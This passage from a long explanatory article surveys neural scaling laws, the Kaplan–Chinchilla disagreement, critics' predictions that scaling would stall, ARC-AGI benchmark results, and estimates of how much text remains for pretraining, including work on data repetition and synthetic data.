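| Total reduction in loss | 6.3% | 4.4% |
| Reduction in loss above the floor | 50% | 56% |

For Chinchilla's budget, the corrected formula gives an optimum of 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind used, so the practical advice did not change. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found another flaw, parameter counts that were ambiguous by up to 15%, but the best ratio was still about 20 tokens per parameter.

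The floor is much less certain. The two fits put it 0.12 apart, which is more than the improvement the corrected formula predicts from 100 times the compute. Nobody has trained a model that reaches the floor, so its height is extrapolated from models well above it. Claims that scaling has nearly exhausted what models can learn from text, or has barely started to, depend heavily on that extrapolation.

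The 11% that Kaplan and colleagues found doesn't hold at every scale, because their formula leaves out the floor. In the corrected formula, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor, but for a model like Chinchilla that reduction is less than 3% of the total loss. The two formulas predict the same rate of improvement at around 10²⁰ FLOP, within the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied. With more compute than that, the corrected formula predicts ever smaller percentage reductions in total loss.

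### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, had skewed Kaplan and colleagues' results. Developers usually lower it toward the end of a run, which improves the loss. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run for the same length, so a loss measured partway through was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that most of the models in the earlier study were very small.

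Later work confirmed that model size contributed to the gap, but not that the learning rate did. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attributed most of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues' decision to leave embeddings out of their parameter counts, which had made their trends cleaner. Embeddings are the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The table is a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but it can be half of the parameters in a model with 20 million. When Pearce and Song applied the Chinchilla formula to models of the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used, without counting embeddings, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73.

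They then trained five tiny models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. The largest run used about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a small fraction of what AlexNet needed in 2012. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the older law and traced the gap to the compute used by the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and optimizer settings that did not suit every model size. After fixing these, they got excellent agreement with Chinchilla. They also found that carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential.

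Pearce and Song therefore needed very little compute to explain the error, though they already knew the right answer from DeepMind's larger runs. Before those runs, results from small models had closely fit a straight line, but its slope was wrong for large models. Developers who relied on that line trained models like GPT-3 on less than a tenth of the text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for a model that size.

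### Where the exponents might come from

Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory for any of their laws, and admitted that this made it hard to know when to trust them. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used measurements of the text to calculate the exponent for data.

They start from the fact that distant words still carry some information about the next one, but less than nearby words do. The correlation between two tokens *n* positions apart shrinks roughly as *n*^−β. A model can only learn a correlation that stands out from chance, and in a dataset of *D* tokens the chance fluctuations are about 1/√*D*. Setting the two equal gives the longest distance over which the model can learn to use context:

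*n* ≈ *D*^(1/(2β))

The group also measured how much uncertainty about the next token remains when a reader knows the previous *n* tokens. It approaches its floor as *n*^−γ. Substituting the distance above gives the loss above the floor:

loss above the floor ∝ *D*^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, it is 0.141. The group trained small Transformers on both, and the losses fell at close to the predicted rates. But their measurements cover contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and do not show whether the theory holds for models that learn from trillions of tokens.

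If it does, the slope depends mostly on the text, and a broad class of deep networks would share it. This would explain why Hestness and colleagues' better methods lowered the line without changing its slope. But this holds only if a network quickly learns to use whatever context it can reach, and the group expects some designs to fail at this. They also point to artificial languages on which convolutional networks do better than the theory allows, and suggest that an undiscovered kind of network might have a steeper slope on real language. Such a network would be a scale-dependent improvement, far more useful than one that only lowers the line.

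A different explanation starts with word frequencies. In most texts, a few words are very common and many are rare, with frequency falling as a power of a word's rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, analyze a toy model that predicts each token from only the previous one and has limited room to represent the vocabulary. They derive a power law in the model's size from Zipf's law, and experiments on two real text collections closely match it. Neither theory settles the matter, and Cagnetta and colleagues cite work in which power laws appear even when the training data contain no power-law pattern.

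### What a power law does not guarantee

A power law that fits one range may fail outside it. Still, shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss with high accuracy from smaller runs that used as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). But OpenAI had spent much of the project making its training behave the same way at every scale, and less careful fits easily go wrong. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, shows that reasonable choices about training and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to check them. In one test in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it.

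Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their data, which suggested that the best large models might be even smaller than they recommended. They also trained on less than one full pass through their text, so their formula doesn't cover repeated data. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter only minimizes loss for a given training budget. Developers often train small models on far more text than that because smaller models are cheaper to run, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

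Developers could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still not know what the model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss could hide abrupt changes in ability. Some abilities may not improve at all as loss falls. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every collection of text and did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but it did worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios.

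## 2018 to 2024: predictions that scaling would stall

The psychologist Gary Marcus, Meta's then-chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and the Google engineer François Chollet argued that scaled-up neural networks would lack some essential ability, even if their loss kept falling. Marcus thought they would stay weak at reasoning, LeCun at planning and Chollet at learning new tasks.

### Marcus on reasoning

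Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, warned that the field might be "approaching a wall". He conceded that with infinite data and compute there might be little need for any other technique, but data are finite, so a system has to cope with cases unlike its training examples. He thought neural networks were good only at filling in between known examples. People can use *schmister*, his made-up word for a sister over 10 but under 21, as soon as they hear the definition, whereas the networks of the time worked best with thousands to billions of examples.

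Marcus cited a network that played the video game Breakout but failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. He also cited a test of sixteen systems that answered questions about a passage. They averaged 75% until researchers added a distracting sentence, which cut the average to 36%. Marcus thought such systems lacked compositionality, the ability to build the meaning of a whole from its parts and their arrangement. A system without it can't tell who is leaving whom in "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary".

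Four years later, in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), he challenged the scaling laws. He argued that Kaplan and colleagues had measured word prediction, not comprehension, and that their curves were only observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had. He cited research in which models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, which applies explicit rules to variables, as algebra and ordinary software do. In a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a game with a new dungeon every time, a purely symbolic program had beaten the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1.

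A neural network that reasoned well about unfamiliar problems, with no symbolic component built in by engineers, would be strong evidence against this view. There are now examples in mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol solved a longstanding open problem, the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and Claude, working with Levent Alpöge, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody could have found either proof by interpolating between known answers. Marcus has since told *Communications of the ACM* that his 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). That claim is much weaker than the essay's title, and progress short of AGI can't refute it.

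### LeCun on world models and planning

LeCun set out his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He argued that an agent needs a world model, which predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. The agent can then try out several plans in the model and carry out the best one. He wanted the model to learn largely from video, and to predict an abstract description of what comes next instead of every pixel, since most visual detail is unpredictable and irrelevant.

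Yann LeCun doubted that text could teach a machine enough about the world. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By the following year, OpenAI's chatbots were answering such questions correctly. He had underestimated what text contains, though a correct answer to one question about a table doesn't show that a system can plan.

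In talks from 2023, LeCun added an argument about long answers. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* at 1% and 1,000 tokens, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. If *e* falls to 0.01%, the same formula gives 90%, so it sets no limit on models that keep getting more accurate. It also assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, but reasoning models often fix their mistakes.

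*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) analyzes accumulated error without assuming that errors are independent. The accumulated error stays below a fixed limit when each token depends mainly on its neighbors, which Majumdar takes to be typical of code. When tokens depend on distant ones, as in free-form writing, the error can't fall below a certain level, though a checker that corrects the text at intervals can reduce it. LeCun's worry therefore applies more to long essays than to programs that a computer can test.

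### Chollet on skill and learning

In December 2017, six months after the Transformer paper, Chollet wrote that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory", and Marcus quoted the remark at the start of his paper. Chollet's more lasting argument, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), was that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks.

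Chollet built the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1 to measure this. Each one shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and he kept the final test puzzles secret. If scaling produced only skill, models would keep failing. A larger model that solved the secret puzzles without training on that kind of puzzle would have refuted him.

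For about five years his prediction held. Scores jumped in December 2024, when o3-preview, which OpenAI had trained with RL to reason at length, scored 75.7% at a cost of $200 a puzzle. The later public version of o3 scored 60.8% at 50 cents a puzzle. Large models that answered without long reasoning still scored low in 2025. Grok 3 scored 5.5% and Llama 4 Maverick 4.4%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 98.5%, also according to ARC Prize.

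ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, used harder puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the top entry in that year's contest, which limited entrants' hardware, scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle. In December the start-up Poetiq put its own prompts and code around GPT-5.2 and scored 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026.

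The contest entrants caught up by December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the winning score as 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four modest GPUs in twelve hours. Several copies of a compressed open model wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another agent revised the answers. The entry used little compute itself, but it relied on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model with well over a hundred billion parameters that Alibaba had already trained.

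### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, comes closer to what LeCun asked for. It consists of small games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal, and then plan. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

Part of the problem was the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and stores its notes. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6's score in July by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. The model itself was unchanged. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000 for the test, and 99.9% for about $19,000 with an adapter that makes the same two changes, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Other models show the same gap, in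 figures from Faisal and ARC Prize:

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The harness doesn't explain most of the progress, though. With ARC Prize's own software, the best score rose from under 1% to over 80% in well under a year.

ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median human tester. The model wrote down the rules of each game as compact logical statements in its own shorthand and used them to plan. This is strong evidence that a language model can build and use a world model of an unfamiliar environment. LeCun could still reply that a grid game is far simpler than a physical environment such as a kitchen.

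Practice is the harder issue for Chollet. Developers can make puzzles similar to ARC's and train models on them, and The Decoder attributes models' success on the benchmark to this kind of targeted optimization. Keeping the test puzzles secret rules out memorized answers, but not practice on similar ones. Counting a model's actions within a game also leaves out the experience it gained in training, which Chollet's definition includes. The ARC scores show that models now learn new rules quickly, but not how much experience they needed before they could.

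### Was it scaling that did it?

Critics reply that scaling alone didn't produce these scores, because developers also added RL, tools, search and better harnesses. The companies' own accounts support this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, RL and alignment, and ARC Prize (2025) ranked reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models, adding that AGI would still need new ideas. If scaling means more compute with the method largely unchanged, the critics were right about ARC-AGI-1, where years of larger pretrained models had barely raised the score.

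But this defends a narrower claim than the original. Marcus said that deep learning was hitting a wall, and the systems that got past it use deep learning. RL and long reasoning are also ways to use more compute. If every new training method counts as an exception, no result could refute the prediction.

Marcus's case for symbols has held up better. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic world models. He has a point, since explicit rules helped exactly where he said they would. A harness called Tycho lets a model have an executable world model built and tested. It had already reached 100% on the public practice games in July, according to its developers' entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. A program with no neural network scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a few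 thousandths of a cent each. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger then combined it with the winning neural entry of 2025 and reached 31.53%, better than either alone.

Marcus did not foresee that a network might write the symbols itself. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra developed its own notation. Marcus doubts that the ability is robust, and expects trouble with open-ended work in the real world. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI could do ten specific tasks. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them. The bet is a fairer test than asking whether AI has reached "AGI", because the two men agreed on the tasks in advance.

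### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Kaplan and colleagues had raised the technical version of this doubt, that abilities might change abruptly while loss falls smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then scores rose sharply.

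Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, its score is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 98%, the score rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 82%. Accuracy per token improves gradually, but the score looks flat and then rises sharply. When the researchers gave partial credit instead, many of the jumps became smooth curves. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they found in a large collection of tasks appeared under just two metrics, one of which was all-or-nothing.

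This helps explain the jumps, but they still matter, because someone who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with only nine of its ten tokens right. Forecasters can make better predictions by tracking *p* in small models, but only if *p* follows a steady trend.

Benchmark scores often do not change predictably with scale. Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), reviewed existing data and found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the setup, such as measuring loss on a different text, could alter the trend completely. A lab that tests an idea on small models can therefore correctly predict how it will affect the loss of larger models but still misjudge how it will affect their performance on the tasks the lab cares about.

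Forecasts improve when researchers ask what the best models achieve with a given amount of compute, instead of following a single family. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used test results from thousands of open models. For each benchmark they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below:

attainable score = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*))

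*C* is pretraining compute, *y*₀ is the score at very low compute, *L* is how far the score can rise above *y*₀, and *a* and *b* set where the rise happens and how steep it is. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves give 54% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark and 42% on a set of graduate-level science questions. On four of six benchmarks, the curves fitted to older models also worked for models released over the next few months, with the share of models below the curve within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the old curve at the same compute, which suggests that training methods had improved.

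These results are weaker evidence for scaling than they look. Zhang and colleagues tested their curves only within the range of compute they had already seen, so the test covered later models but not larger ones. Also, a flat line that ignored compute was off by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve.

A curve that levels off may also reflect the task more than the model. Majumdar defines a reliability ceiling for any task:

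*R* = 1 − H(*Y*|*X*) / H(*Y*)

H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the prompt, and H(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the uncertainty is ten bits and the prompt removes eight, *R* is 0.8, and no model of any size or design can beat that without more information. For a proof or a fully specified program, the ceiling is 1. For a medical diagnosis it may be lower, but more test results would raise it. Only tasks that depend on taste have a permanent gap. Benchmark scores roughly fit this pattern. Where the top models have similar scores, mathematics scores are near perfect and most writing scores are well below that, although unreliable grading of writing could produce the same result. Majumdar's theory gives no reason to expect progress to stall in mathematics or programming, but it doesn't predict how much compute it would take to reach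 the ceiling.

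## 2024 to 2025: slower gains from pretraining and a limited supply of text

In November 2024, doubts about scaling began to come from inside the companies that had invested most heavily in it. The first report, The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*, concerned OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion. Employees who had tried Orion found it better than OpenAI's existing models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024). But the improvement was smaller than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Orion might not be reliably better at coding.

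A Bloomberg story, republished by NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, reported similar trouble at two rivals. Google's next version of Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found that it performed better than the older version, but not by as much as it should have, given its size and cost.

All of this came from unnamed employees, and none of these reports gave a loss figure. The models may have done worse than the scaling laws predicted, or the companies may have expected larger gains than the laws predicted. The second explanation fits a detail in *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, which reported that Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training. The rest of the run only quadrupled its compute, while each earlier GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times as much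 as the one before.

The companies' leaders disagreed in public. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "there is no wall". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that scaling laws are only empirical regularities, but that he would bet on them continuing. Sutskever, however, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*).

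In December Sutskever told NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He argued that compute keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet", and he called data the fossil fuel of AI. He also thought that existing data could still take AI further, according to a press account reposted by Low (2024). The talk is therefore compatible with his claim a year later that scaling would keep improving AI. His remark to Reuters about a plateau is harder to reconcile with that claim.

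OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Many people found it disappointing, according to the news site Transformer. The site quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI pretrained GPT-5, released that summer, with less compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier GPT model had used more than the one before.

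### Four explanations for the slowdown

The first explanation for the slower gains is a shortage of data. Two people familiar with Orion told Bloomberg that it was weak at coding partly because OpenAI didn't have enough code to train it on. But OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly in early 2026, when the web held little more text than before, which suggests that the supply of text was not a hard limit. Data may still have been scarce, and researchers may have eased the shortage by finding better data or getting more out of what they had.

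At least two of OpenAI's large training runs for Orion also missed their goals, and researchers ran into unforeseen problems each time, according to Fudzilla's *OpenAI's GPT-5 project stumbles* (2024). *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024) put the cost of each run at about half a billion dollars. The flat stretch in OpenAI's loss from 2023 to 2025 fits this account, but a shortage of chips would have produced the same pattern.

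The case for a chip shortage is stronger. Another hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for such a run. That would have occupied perhaps half its chips for three months, when it also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. GPT-4.5 was therefore a smaller increase in compute than its predecessors, so its gain should have been smaller too. OpenAI's loss then fell after large new data centers had begun to open, as we would expect if chips had been the limit.

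Finally, according to Transformer, teaching models to reason at length had for a time brought gains comparable to those of a larger pretraining run, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". GPT-5 is the best evidence for this, because OpenAI chose to release a better reasoning model in mid-2025 instead of waiting another year for a larger one.

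The last two explanations reinforce each other, because a company short of chips will use them where they are most useful. They also explain most of what happened without assuming that the scaling laws failed. But they don't address Sutskever's argument about the internet, because even a company with unlimited chips would need data to train on.

### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in 2024. They start with Google's index, which holds about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. These figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens. After accounting for the uncertainty in each figure, their central estimate is 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

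Villalobos and colleagues then adjust for quality and repetition. Much of the web is junk, and they judge that developers can use 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without hurting a model. Because developers can also train on the same text several times, they multiply the supply by up to five. In their 2024 summary, they estimate an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

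The group projected in two ways when developers would use all the available text. The first projection extended the growth of the datasets behind notable language models, which had grown about 2.4-fold a year. The largest in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. The second started from expected compute and assumed 20 tokens per parameter. Combining the two gave a median date of 2028 and an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. If developers train smaller models on more text, with five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, the date moves to 2027.

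These dates depend heavily on how they are estimated. In 2022 the same group had predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They moved the date after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections such as books, and that repeating text during training does little harm at first.

In late 2026 it is still unclear whether the forecast is right. If the largest datasets have kept growing 2.4-fold a year since Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, they now hold roughly 140 trillion, about half the central estimate. Outsiders can't check this because the leading companies seldom publish the size of their datasets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more pessimistic, estimating that the public internet has about 10 trillion high-quality tokens and that training sets are already close to that size. But Villalobos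 and colleagues reached the same figure in 2022 and later abandoned it, and Llama 3's training set had passed it by 2024.

The supply of text isn't growing much either. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while compute for pretraining grows fourfold. A rising share of the new pages is also AI-generated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026.

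Private text from social media and messaging apps could bring the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but at the projected growth in demand this would delay the limit by only a year and a half. Using it would also violate users' privacy. Paying people to write more text isn't practical. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

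In the corrected Chinchilla formula, limited data added 0.075 to Chinchilla's loss and would add about 0.011 with 300 trillion tokens. If the formula holds that far, which nobody has tested, most of the reduction in loss that more text can bring would come before the text ran out. Developers could also keep the data fixed and enlarge the model. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could help by up to as much as another hundredfold increase in compute would, before the gains level off.

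### What a repeated token is worth

A model can be trained on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how much this helps in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes through the same text. After four passes through 44 billion tokens, their largest model had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one pass through 178 billion tokens.

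They summarized the results by assuming that a token loses a fixed fraction of its value each time the model sees it again:

*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))

*U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of repetitions (passes minus one), and *D*′ is the amount of fresh text that would have helped the model as much. *R*\* sets how slowly the value of repeated text falls, and its fitted value is about 15.

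For four passes, *R* is 3 and e^(−3/15) is 0.819, so the repetitions are worth 15 × 0.181 = 2.7 passes of fresh text. For 40 passes, *R* is 39 and e^(−39/15) is 0.074, so the repetitions are worth 15 × 0.926 = 13.9 passes.

| Passes | Equivalent passes of fresh text | Average value of a repeated token | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 91% | 85% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 36% | 8% |
| No limit | 16 | approaches 0 | approaches 0 |

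The figure for 40 passes overstates the benefit of repetition. In this formula more repetition can never hurt, but in practice a model eventually overfits, which means it memorizes its training text and predicts new text worse. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in models trained for 44 passes, whose loss rose midway through training.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fixed this by counting repeated tokens as fresh and adding a penalty for overfitting:

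*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/(*U*(1 + *R*))^*b* + *P* × *R* × *N*/*U*

*P* is a constant, so the penalty grows with the number of repetitions and the number of parameters per unique token. The group trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters to fit this formula and more flexible versions of it, then tested the best version against competing formulas. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the older formula gave a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data, which had a perplexity of 19.3. The new one gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which resulted in a lower perplexity of 17.7.

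Do larger models tolerate less repetition? Earlier studies had disagreed, and Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that the answer depends on what researchers hold fixed. They compared each repeated run both with one pass over the same text and with the same amount of fresh text. The extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte, closely followed

extra loss = 0.0203 × (*R* × *N*/*U*)^1.07

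Compared with training on fresh text, making four passes over the same text raised the loss by about 0.003 bits per byte with 20 unique tokens per parameter, and by about 0.03 with two. So the best number of passes barely changes if the text grows along with the model. With the text fixed at a billion tokens, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Companies that have already collected most of the web are closer to having a fixed amount of text.

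Studies disagree about how the value of repeated tokens changes as the amount of text per parameter rises. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that it falls, while Chai and Xiong found that it rises. Qin and colleagues inferred the value from a fitted scaling law. Chai and Xiong measured it directly from the losses of models trained on fresh text, and the trend disappeared when they applied the indirect method to their own runs. This favors their result, though it comes from models with at most 361 million parameters.

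### Learning more from the same text

All these estimates depend on how developers train their models. Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of text. With the usual method, more passes over the text and more parameters helped at first and then made the model worse.

They first increased weight decay, a small pull toward zero on every parameter at each training step, which makes memorizing harder. The best setting for their largest models was over 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss kept falling as models grew. They also tried ensembles, in which several models are trained separately and their predictions averaged. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the group's estimate for a single model of unlimited size. One theory is that ensembles help because each model happens to learn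 different features of the text.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Saving in data |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method, tuned | 3.75 | none |
| Strong weight decay, model of unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29-fold |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17-fold |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The group did train an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, which achieved a 3.75-fold saving. Each model took roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, about as much as the big Transformer of 2017. Running five models for every answer would take a lot of compute, but the group also trained a single 300-million-parameter model on text from an ensemble of eight, which kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit.

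In a more practical test, the group continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token set of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained in the ordinary way on the full set.

Other groups have confirmed the importance of weight decay. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, rechecked reports that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked words, learn more from limited text than standard models do. With ordinary weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the standard model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.48 and the standard model 3.42, so most of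 the reported advantage came from poor tuning of the standard model. Masking some of the input still helped a standard model a little, about as much as having 1.3 times the text.

Weight decay may also explain a disagreement about model size. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) argues that, for any fixed dataset, increasing model size beyond a certain point worsens the best achievable loss, even with unlimited compute. Kim and colleagues found no such point in models up to 140 times larger than the Chinchilla ratio would give for their amount of data. But they retuned the weight decay for each size, whereas Bryant and Liu's formula assumes a fixed training recipe.

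At the growth rate Villalobos and colleagues use, a fivefold saving in data at the frontier would delay the limit by almost two years. Kim and colleagues expect the saving to persist with more data, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what Llama 3 used.

### Synthetic data and model collapse

Developers can also have models write new text. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the usual process, in which a strong model turns a small amount of real text into a large pool of synthetic text. Developers train a new model on this pool, which can then write the text for the next round. Qin and colleagues, for example, had a small model rewrite each web document up to 16 times, as questions, mathematics problems, FAQs or tables.

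Errors and omissions can build up when models learn from text written by earlier models. Suppose that one sentence in 1,000 contains a rare expression, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression, in which case the successor can't learn it or pass it on. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this effect, known as model collapse, in 2023. Over successive rounds of training on their own output, models produced increasingly uniform and unrealistic text.

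Developers can avoid collapse by keeping human text in the training data, because rare expressions then reappear in every round. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens and had it generate text. They then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original tokens. The new model did better than the first, even though the generated text drew on no other data, and it matched their estimate of how well a single model of unlimited size would do. The new model probably improves because it combines what the first model learned with what it learns itself, like an ensemble of two.

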